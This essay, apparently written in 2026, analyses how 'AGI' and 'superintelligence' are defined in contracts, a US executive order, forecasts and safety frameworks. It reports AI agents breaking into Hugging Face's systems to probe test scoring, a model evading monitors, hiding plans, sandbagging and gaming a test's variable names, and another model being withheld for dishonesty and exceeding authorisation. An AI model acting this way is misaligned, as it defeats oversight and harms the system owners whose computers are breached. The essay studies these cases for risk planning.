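They changed two months later. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published the same text.

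| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
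| Other companies' clouds | Microsoft's Azure has exclusive access for developers until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, usually on Azure first |

The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. It describes the revenue share payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the clause was no longer in force. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* also report that the clause is no longer in the deal. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer had contractual consequences supports these accounts.

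The companies dropped the AGI clause as part of a wider commercial exchange, not because they had agreed about AGI. According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, the negotiations began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft feared that this would breach its Azure contract. OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon the day after the new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, and in return it got a cap on the total and the freedom to use other clouds. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but gained certainty about how long the payments would last.

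Both sides can check a fixed end date and neither can bring it forward, but it also stays the same whatever OpenAI builds. If OpenAI trained a dangerously capable system in 2031, Microsoft's licence would cover it, which is what the original clause was meant to prevent. The October 2025 announcement mentioned safety guardrails for models built after AGI, and the April announcement does not. The companies may have kept some protections in the unpublished contract, but the arrival of AGI no longer determines when Microsoft's licence ends.

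### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other official material, as far as the law permits. The order does not require them to change statutes or rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (Hindustan Times) reprints the full text.

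Section 3 gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for a given set of human-defined objectives. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a spam filter, which people give the objective of catching junk mail and which decides what reaches the inbox. It also covers programs that recommend films or predict which tax returns contain mistakes.

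Millions of instances of Super Intelligence therefore exist, and they existed before Trump signed the order. This follows from the meaning assigned to the term and has no bearing on whether anything meets Bostrom's definition. Someone who cites the order as official recognition that superintelligence has arrived is confusing the two meanings.

The order encourages this confusion. Section 1 justifies the new name by saying that "today's frontier systems" amplify human ingenuity in nearly every domain, but Section 3 applies the name to every system in the statutory definition, however simple. The order also claims that current technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. That may be true of particular products, but the researchers who introduced the term in the 1950s hoped that machines would one day simulate every aspect of intelligence,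 which no one has clearly shown a machine can do.

Trump gave other reasons in public. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he complained to the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On the day of the order he said, "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter controls on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that is the aim, "super" is praise, and the people choosing the name did not need to say what AI must surpass.

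The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops AI standards, has already posted a notice that it is changing its language. The order also directs the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm advises companies to choose their words carefully in bids and filings, but to keep the old terms when citing existing laws and contracts. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty.

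Mondaq's article warns that federal language may drift over time from the terms used in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules. A firm might then have to show a federal agency that its "SI" controls are the same ones it describes to a state regulator as "AI" controls.

### A definition still to come

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and to list the other laws that would need to change. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and there appears to be no public text yet.

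Only Congress can change the statutory definition, as Arnold & Porter point out. A change could have much larger effects than the order, because other laws rely on the existing definition. Suppose a law requires agencies to review every "artificial intelligence" system they use to decide benefit claims. If Congress replaced the definition with one limited to very advanced systems, an old fraud-detection program might no longer need a review, even if its mistakes did as much harm as before. A broader definition could cover software that nobody had thought of as AI. Congress could avoid both results by defining Super Intelligence separately and leaving the definition of AI unchanged.

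The proposal is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in Section 1, which will be hard to turn into a test. "Unlock new forms of creativity" does not specify how much creativity or compared with what, so a word processor might qualify. To define a narrower class, a drafter would have to add something the order lacks, such as a task list, a comparison group or an amount of computing power.

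In late November Trump claimed the term would soon be compulsory outside government too. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) quotes his post that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory" because he likes "ACCURACY in language". The SEC regulates what companies tell investors. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details, so the post is evidence of what Trump wants but not yet of a rule.

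The SEC has the power to define terms, and it could tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies that kept using "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, and the SEC would have to weigh what switching terms would cost companies. Companies could sue, arguing that the First Amendment protects them from being forced to use the government's words.

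The argument from accuracy seems weak. An investor who reads that a company's products use "super intelligence" might reasonably expect something far more capable than people, when the company may only have a program that forecasts demand for shoes. A filing could avoid misleading her by printing the statutory definition next to the term, but "artificial intelligence" already has that definition and is less confusing.

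### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the executive order does not refer to it. According to Arnold & Porter, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced AI models:

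- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

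The words in the accord's title affect its publicity more than its content, because none of these steps requires anyone to decide whether a model is superintelligent. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model's ability to help with chemical weapons and fixed the faults it found. If the accord had applied only once a company built a superintelligence, every signatory could have argued that it had no duties yet.

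The commitments are voluntary, but Arnold & Porter think they could still have legal consequences. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and the SEC might act if a listed company misled investors about its compliance. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and courts and insurers might come to expect them of any reasonably careful company, even one that never signed. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time".

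### Laws and bills that use the older meanings

Congress has also used both words in something closer to their older senses. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI and planning how the department should govern them. It can begin before any AGI exists, and nobody has to certify that one does. How broadly the committee reads the term would affect what it studies, but no company would lose a licence over it, so a court would have little occasion to decide what AGI means.

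Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. If passed, it would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part before deploying them. The bill sets three main conditions for artificial superintelligence: the AI can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

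The second condition is much weaker than Bostrom's. A system that only matches people in most domains would be an AGI under many definitions, but it would not greatly exceed anyone. Like the OpenAI contract, the condition also doesn't specify which people and which domains to use, so an agency would have to choose them. The third condition depends on what a system could "plausibly" do, so the department would need expert judgment about behaviour it had not yet seen. That judgment would be hard to defend in court against a developer, but a regulator who waited for the behaviour to occur might act too late.

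The department could still run most of the programme. The bill treats a system as "advanced", and so subject to testing, if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it from its records, and the department can check it without deciding whether the system is superintelligent.

If the bill became law in its present form, the Department of Energy would have to use two very similar terms with different meanings. American courts generally follow a statute's own definition even when it differs from ordinary usage, so "artificial superintelligence" would mean only AI that met the bill's three conditions. But under Executive Order 14434, the department would have to call all AI "Super Intelligence" in its letters and reports. It might therefore have to report that a "Super Intelligence"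 had passed its tests but was not an "artificial superintelligence" under the bill's definition.

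## Do the categories help or mislead people who plan for AI risk?

The categories of AGI and superintelligence help people think about dangers that no existing system has shown, but they are poor guides to when those dangers will arrive. Forecast dates for AGI differ by decades depending on the wording of the question. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's computers while people still disagreed about whether any system was AGI.

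### Reasoning without an example

A category with no instances lets people discuss the risks of machines that don't exist, such as one that runs its own power stations and chip factories and no longer needs people. Someone who looked only at existing AI would list the problems it already causes, like invented facts and help with fraud, and would probably leave that possibility out.

Planners can also work out what would follow from a property before anyone builds a system that has it. For example, Gubrud argued in 1997 that AGI would destabilise arms races. He did not need to know how the machines would work. His argument could be wrong, but other people have had nearly thirty years to check it and look for remedies.

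That time has a value. If a treaty on military AI would take eight years to negotiate, diplomats who wait for everyone to agree that AGI exists will go without one for the next eight years. Starting early costs money and effort, which are wasted if the machines never come. On average, preparation pays when

pB > C

where p is the chance that the danger arrives while the preparation is still useful, B is the harm that the preparation would prevent, and C is its cost. If p is 2%, B has to be more than 50 times C.

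### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets to limit cars, but few people foresaw the traffic. Once the traffic came, many residents lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

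A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes much the same problem for ethicists. Their analysis is most useful in advance, when nobody can know exactly how a technology will work or what risks it will pose. A shorter version for the Oxford Martin School concludes that analysing idealised technologies can produce only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations.

This rule seems too strict. The idea that machines might one day design better machines is a good enough reason to pay someone to track how much AI design is already automated, even though it does not help a government decide which computer chips to license.

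Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. A monitoring programme fits this advice well, since a government can expand it or close it down, but a crash programme to build AGI before a rival does would be hard to reverse.

### When "if" turns into "when"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to a habit he saw in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. People start with a technology that might be possible, then treat it as definitely coming, and conclude that one of its consequences demands attention now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

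In one of his examples, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That conditional is reasonable, but in its shortened form, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality is already complicit in murder. An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way if it moves from what a superintelligence could do to what people must do before it arrives, without asking whether it will arrive.

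In terms of the inequality above, Nordmann thinks speculators exaggerate p and overlook part of C. He regards ethical concern as scarce, so attention given to an unlikely future is taken away from technologies that are changing people's lives now. He contrasts these debates with the one about global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

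Nordmann also distrusts extrapolated trends. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, patients who could not move could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute four years later. The minutes suggested that a "similar rate of progress" might bring patients close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. If the speed had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, patients would have managed about four words a minute in 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 2.1 each year, they would have reached the speed of speech around 2013. Neither projection would have predicted the results that two American teams reported in 2023, when implants let people who had lost their speech communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, at most about half the speed of conversation.

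Nordmann makes a related complaint about Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann accuses him of inferring that both outcomes are equally likely because neither is certain. That is slightly unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years was important to consider. But Bostrom also called the assumption that AI was impossible or thousands of years away "at least as unwarranted" as its opposite, and he gave no evidence for either assumption in that passage.

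The best reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely danger can deserve attention if it is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. To find out which remote possibilities are worth preventing, people have to think about some that are not. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation about computing can raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. But if people can imagine a harm as large as they like, they can use this reply to justify attention to any danger, however improbable. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he does not count it as applied ethics.

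Planners can also use Nordmann's comparison with global warming to meet his objection. They can now start with the questions he wanted people to ask first, by measuring the abilities of actual AI systems and asking whether those abilities will keep improving.

### A cloud seen from inside

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects to the term itself in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026). She thinks "AGI" was useful when no machine came close to meeting any definition of it. The term pointed towards something much more capable and general than a spam filter, and the details hardly mattered. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which looks like a single thing only from a distance.

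If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, today's best systems meet some definitions and fall far short of others. Toner imagines a conversation in which one person uses "AGI" for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. She would prefer people to name the change they expect and explain what would cause it:

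- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needed people for energy, chips or anything else could dispense with them.
- AI that was conscious, or had moral status for another reason, should change how people treat it.

These developments could come in any order, and they call for different preparations. A pension fund might care about the job losses but not need a theory of machine consciousness. Each item also connects a property to a consequence, so planners who followed Toner's advice could drop the label and keep the kind of reasoning that made the categories useful.

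Someone could instead keep the label and define it strictly. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd discusses a definition that requires an AI to be good enough that an employer would prefer to hire it over a person for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly doesn't meet this definition yet, and that the point of a definition is to pick out an important concept. A strict definition works well in a report that states it on the first page, but it doesn't help someone who reads only the headline and assumes their own.

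Toner thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to be useful for indicating a direction. A LessWrong commentary on her essay, also called *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, argues against this that developers could bring current systems to superintelligence where answers are easy to verify, by using more computation on each problem. A more immediate problem is that Meta, Microsoft and the US government have already given the word definitions that are easier to meet.

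### Would anyone need to act on a declaration?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even an agreed definition would not help much. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, where the explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI to have no such obvious threshold and no immediate effect.

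Their main reason is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, which is its ability to do specified tasks correctly, from its power to change the world, which depends on the access and permissions people give it. An AI might know enough to be a medical researcher but be unable to do the job because society would not let it run large experiments on patients. Nobody could therefore tell when a system is released whether it would transform the economy, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people could sensibly call it AGI only in retrospect.

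Events in September 2026 partly tested this view. Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived, no contract depended on it any longer, and interest rates barely responded to Astra's release. The test is weak because so many experts disagreed with them. A declaration that almost everyone believed might have had more effect.

Slow adoption is a less convincing reason for calm when AI is used for AI research. A company that builds an AI system to do this research can put it to work the same day, without waiting for hospitals or banks to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and the need for real-world data. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that AI systems might improve their successors without such limits. They want early warning systems for this, and point out that definitions of AGI would not provide one, because a system could be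 AGI and still be far from improving itself, or could be close to improving itself without being AGI. Their dispute with people who fear an intelligence explosion is about the bottlenecks, which both sides could investigate without using the word "AGI".

### Planning for a goal one does not share

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six "traps" for researchers who make AGI their goal. In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. In the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit because of luck or money. The other traps are bad science, hidden value judgments, the exclusion of affected communities and disciplines, and "generality debt".

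Generality debt is the most relevant to safety. Developers incur it when they rely on a system's supposed generality to postpone deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know how much traffic it has to carry, but a product is much harder to test under normal operating conditions if its maker says it is for everything.

The position paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. It credits Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, but argues that a better definition would not be enough, partly because AGI appeals to many people as a single goal for the whole field, and partly because the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

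Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how hype about AGI can last. Companies promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investors continue to pay. A technology whose uses remain vague can recover from a failure more easily than a narrowly defined one such as insulin.

These are good reasons not to aim at AGI, but a risk planner is not choosing a research goal. While OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AGI, a government needs some way to discuss what would happen if those companies succeeded. Companies benefit from hype, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. That is a reason not to rely on their predictions of when AGI will arrive, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

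### Forecasts of what?

Independent forecasts are not much easier to use. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked about human-level performance in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047.
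- Full automation of labour: for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply too. So for any year t,

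P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t)

The forecasts show the reverse. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, since most answered only some of the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupations", or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines,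 despite the instruction to the contrary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes that last mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

Even the form of the question affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

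Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast date by 69 years. By comparison, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

More recent forecasts use other definitions. Metaculus, a website where people predict events, has two main questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction.

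| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023: tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023: occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, solves language puzzles, does well in school mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
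| Metaculus, July 2026: "first general AI system" | One system passes a longer, harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: experts | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

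The condition in the last two rows is easy to miss. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who gave that estimate and a conditional median of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

The Metaculus questions have the clearest tests, but a system could pass them and still be unable to do most jobs. AI Snake Oil makes this criticism of another Metaculus question, which uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to define parity with people. The panel's definition is closer to what a labour ministry wants to know, but harder to check.

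A median may also be the wrong number for planning. Engineers build flood defences for rare floods, not for an average year. The 2023 survey put the chance of machines doing every task better than people by 2027 at 10%. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that high-level machine intelligence will come after the events planners need to watch. It suggests forecasting a "point of no return", when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. But it accepts that they might lose this ability gradually, and that forecasting the point would mean forecasting narrower events first.

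Narrower forecasts are also easier to check. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed solution to Navier–Stokes, which is one of those problems, that forecast was more than twenty years too late, and people can see this without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

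In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

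At the time there was no agreement that any system was AGI, and the claims by Brockman and Huang came almost two months later. The agents needed to find weaknesses in software, write working code and share what they learned, but not to match people at law, teaching or folding laundry. A safety plan that took effect only when experts agreed that AGI existed would not have applied to these agents, but a capability threshold for hacking might have.

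The incident provides much less evidence about superintelligence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. Neither the success against these agents nor the failure to isolate them shows whether people could control a system far better than they are at hacking and planning. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what similar agents would do in an ordinary office.

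Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the incident should change someone's mind. Let H be the claim that a superintelligence, if anyone built one, would escape human control, and let E be an incident like this one. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose she gave H a 10% chance at first, or odds of 1 to 9. She thought such an incident was 90% likely if H was true and 60% likely if it was false, since badly isolated agents could cause trouble either way. Her odds rise to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. She would need to raise her estimate further only if she had thought such incidents were very unlikely if H was false.

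Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power helps explain what went wrong, but the incident also exposes a problem with it. The agents gained access that nobody meant to give them, so a developer cannot simply decide how much power a system will have. A defender could reply that the same agents would have done no harm with better isolation. That may be true, but capable agents are more likely to find whatever gaps remain. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, but those incentives may be weaker during testing, before there are any customers to lose.

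People reasoning about hypothetical machines had anticipated something like this. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to seek resources, because resources help with most goals. Access to another company's computers is one such resource. His argument depends on a system having goals and enough skill to pursue them, so it can apply to agents that fall well short of AGI.

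## How can rules be written for AI systems that do not exist yet?

Companies and lawmakers can write rules for future AI without deciding what AGI is. They can name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and state what a developer must do once a model has it. They can also base a rule on something that tends to come before the ability, such as a very large amount of training. Rules of both kinds already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI found that a model had met, for the first time, a threshold the company had defined well over a year earlier.

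### If a model can do X

Rules of the first kind have the form "if a model shows ability X, safeguard Y must be in place". The stated level of X is a capability threshold. Like Good's claim about an ultraintelligent machine, the rule is a conditional, so people can criticise it and commit to it while no model has X. Someone also has to choose tests for X, decide how close to the threshold a result must be before anyone acts, and judge whether Y works.

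OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI selects abilities that it can measure and that could plausibly lead to severe harm of a new kind that would be immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. At "High", a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. At "Critical", a model creates a danger without ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

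The Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to Good's intelligence explosion. A model can meet it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which again requires deciding what counts as superhuman. It can also meet it by speeding up research so much that a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. This second condition is easier to recognise, but if OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would already have built about three new generations.

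### How "Critical" got its first instance

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target without human guidance, given only a general goal.

In April 2025 OpenAI stated that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. The second half of the rule, on what to do if a model became Critical, was mostly unspecified. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It is reasonable not to design detailed safeguards for an unknown machine, but OpenAI would have to write the standard later, when it might have a valuable product waiting.

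OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs of danger. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A contract that depends on a verdict of AGI has no intermediate stage for cases where AGI cannot be ruled out.

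Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to the company's largest planned run. OpenAI was responding partly to the threshold and partly to the break-in at Hugging Face. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it checked. If it detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

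Smaller training runs continued, so these measures were not a complete halt. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when it specified a Critical standard. The August announcements list many controls but do not identify which of them made up that standard.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety, gives the evidence. In one test, experts gave Astra a goal, a web browser's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a hardened operating system.

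Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra was much more capable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less capable than the definition seems to require. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. Those seven failures are weak evidence that Astra could not do such tasks, because a model with an independent one-in-three chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

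A strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and spent time and money as a result, although calling a model the first of its kind also advertises what it can do. The wording mattered less than it did for AGI because the tests measured something close to the actual danger. People could disagree about the word "many" and still agree that software companies needed to fix the flaws Astra had found.

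### What the designation changed

OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it, so the designation changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI admitted that this would also hinder some agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI added separate software to detect and stop misuse.

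A rule that requires a particular safeguard at a given level of capability can fail if more capable models make that safeguard less effective. Monitoring became less dependable between OpenAI's Sol and its more capable model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. In ordinary tests, though, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

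On 27 October, eight weeks after the designation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model costs half as much as the earlier GPT-5.6 Terra and is available to all ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. It has the protections built for Astra, but a rule designed for one exceptional model now has to work for a cheap product that companies might use for routine tasks such as processing invoices.

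OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The model was less honest about what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised, according to an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A threshold based only on ability would miss these faults of behaviour, since a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable.

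### A threshold that is still empty

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that could help people create novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, the company judged that its models had not met that threshold. OpenAI similarly concluded, based on four tests, that Astra had not met OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology.

| What the model had to predict | Warning level | Astra's best score |
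|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells would package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations would affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations would appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolved together | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the warning levels, but this is less direct evidence than a working attack on a browser. Asking a model to design a dangerous virus and then making it would be reckless, so the testers used safer tasks that need some of the same skills. OpenAI calls the warning levels preliminary and says most were difficult to set. One successful attack can show that a model meets a cybersecurity threshold, but a model that fails a test might still succeed by another method.

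Tests can mislead in other ways. OpenAI retired an older biology test partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Refusals can also hide ability. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. When testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it from the monitors, it was able to avoid detection.

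### Laws that count computation, money and harm

A regulator must be able to check whether a law applies. Four recent laws and bills avoid the words "AGI" and "superintelligence": the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. They use different combinations of training computation, revenue and harm to determine what they cover.

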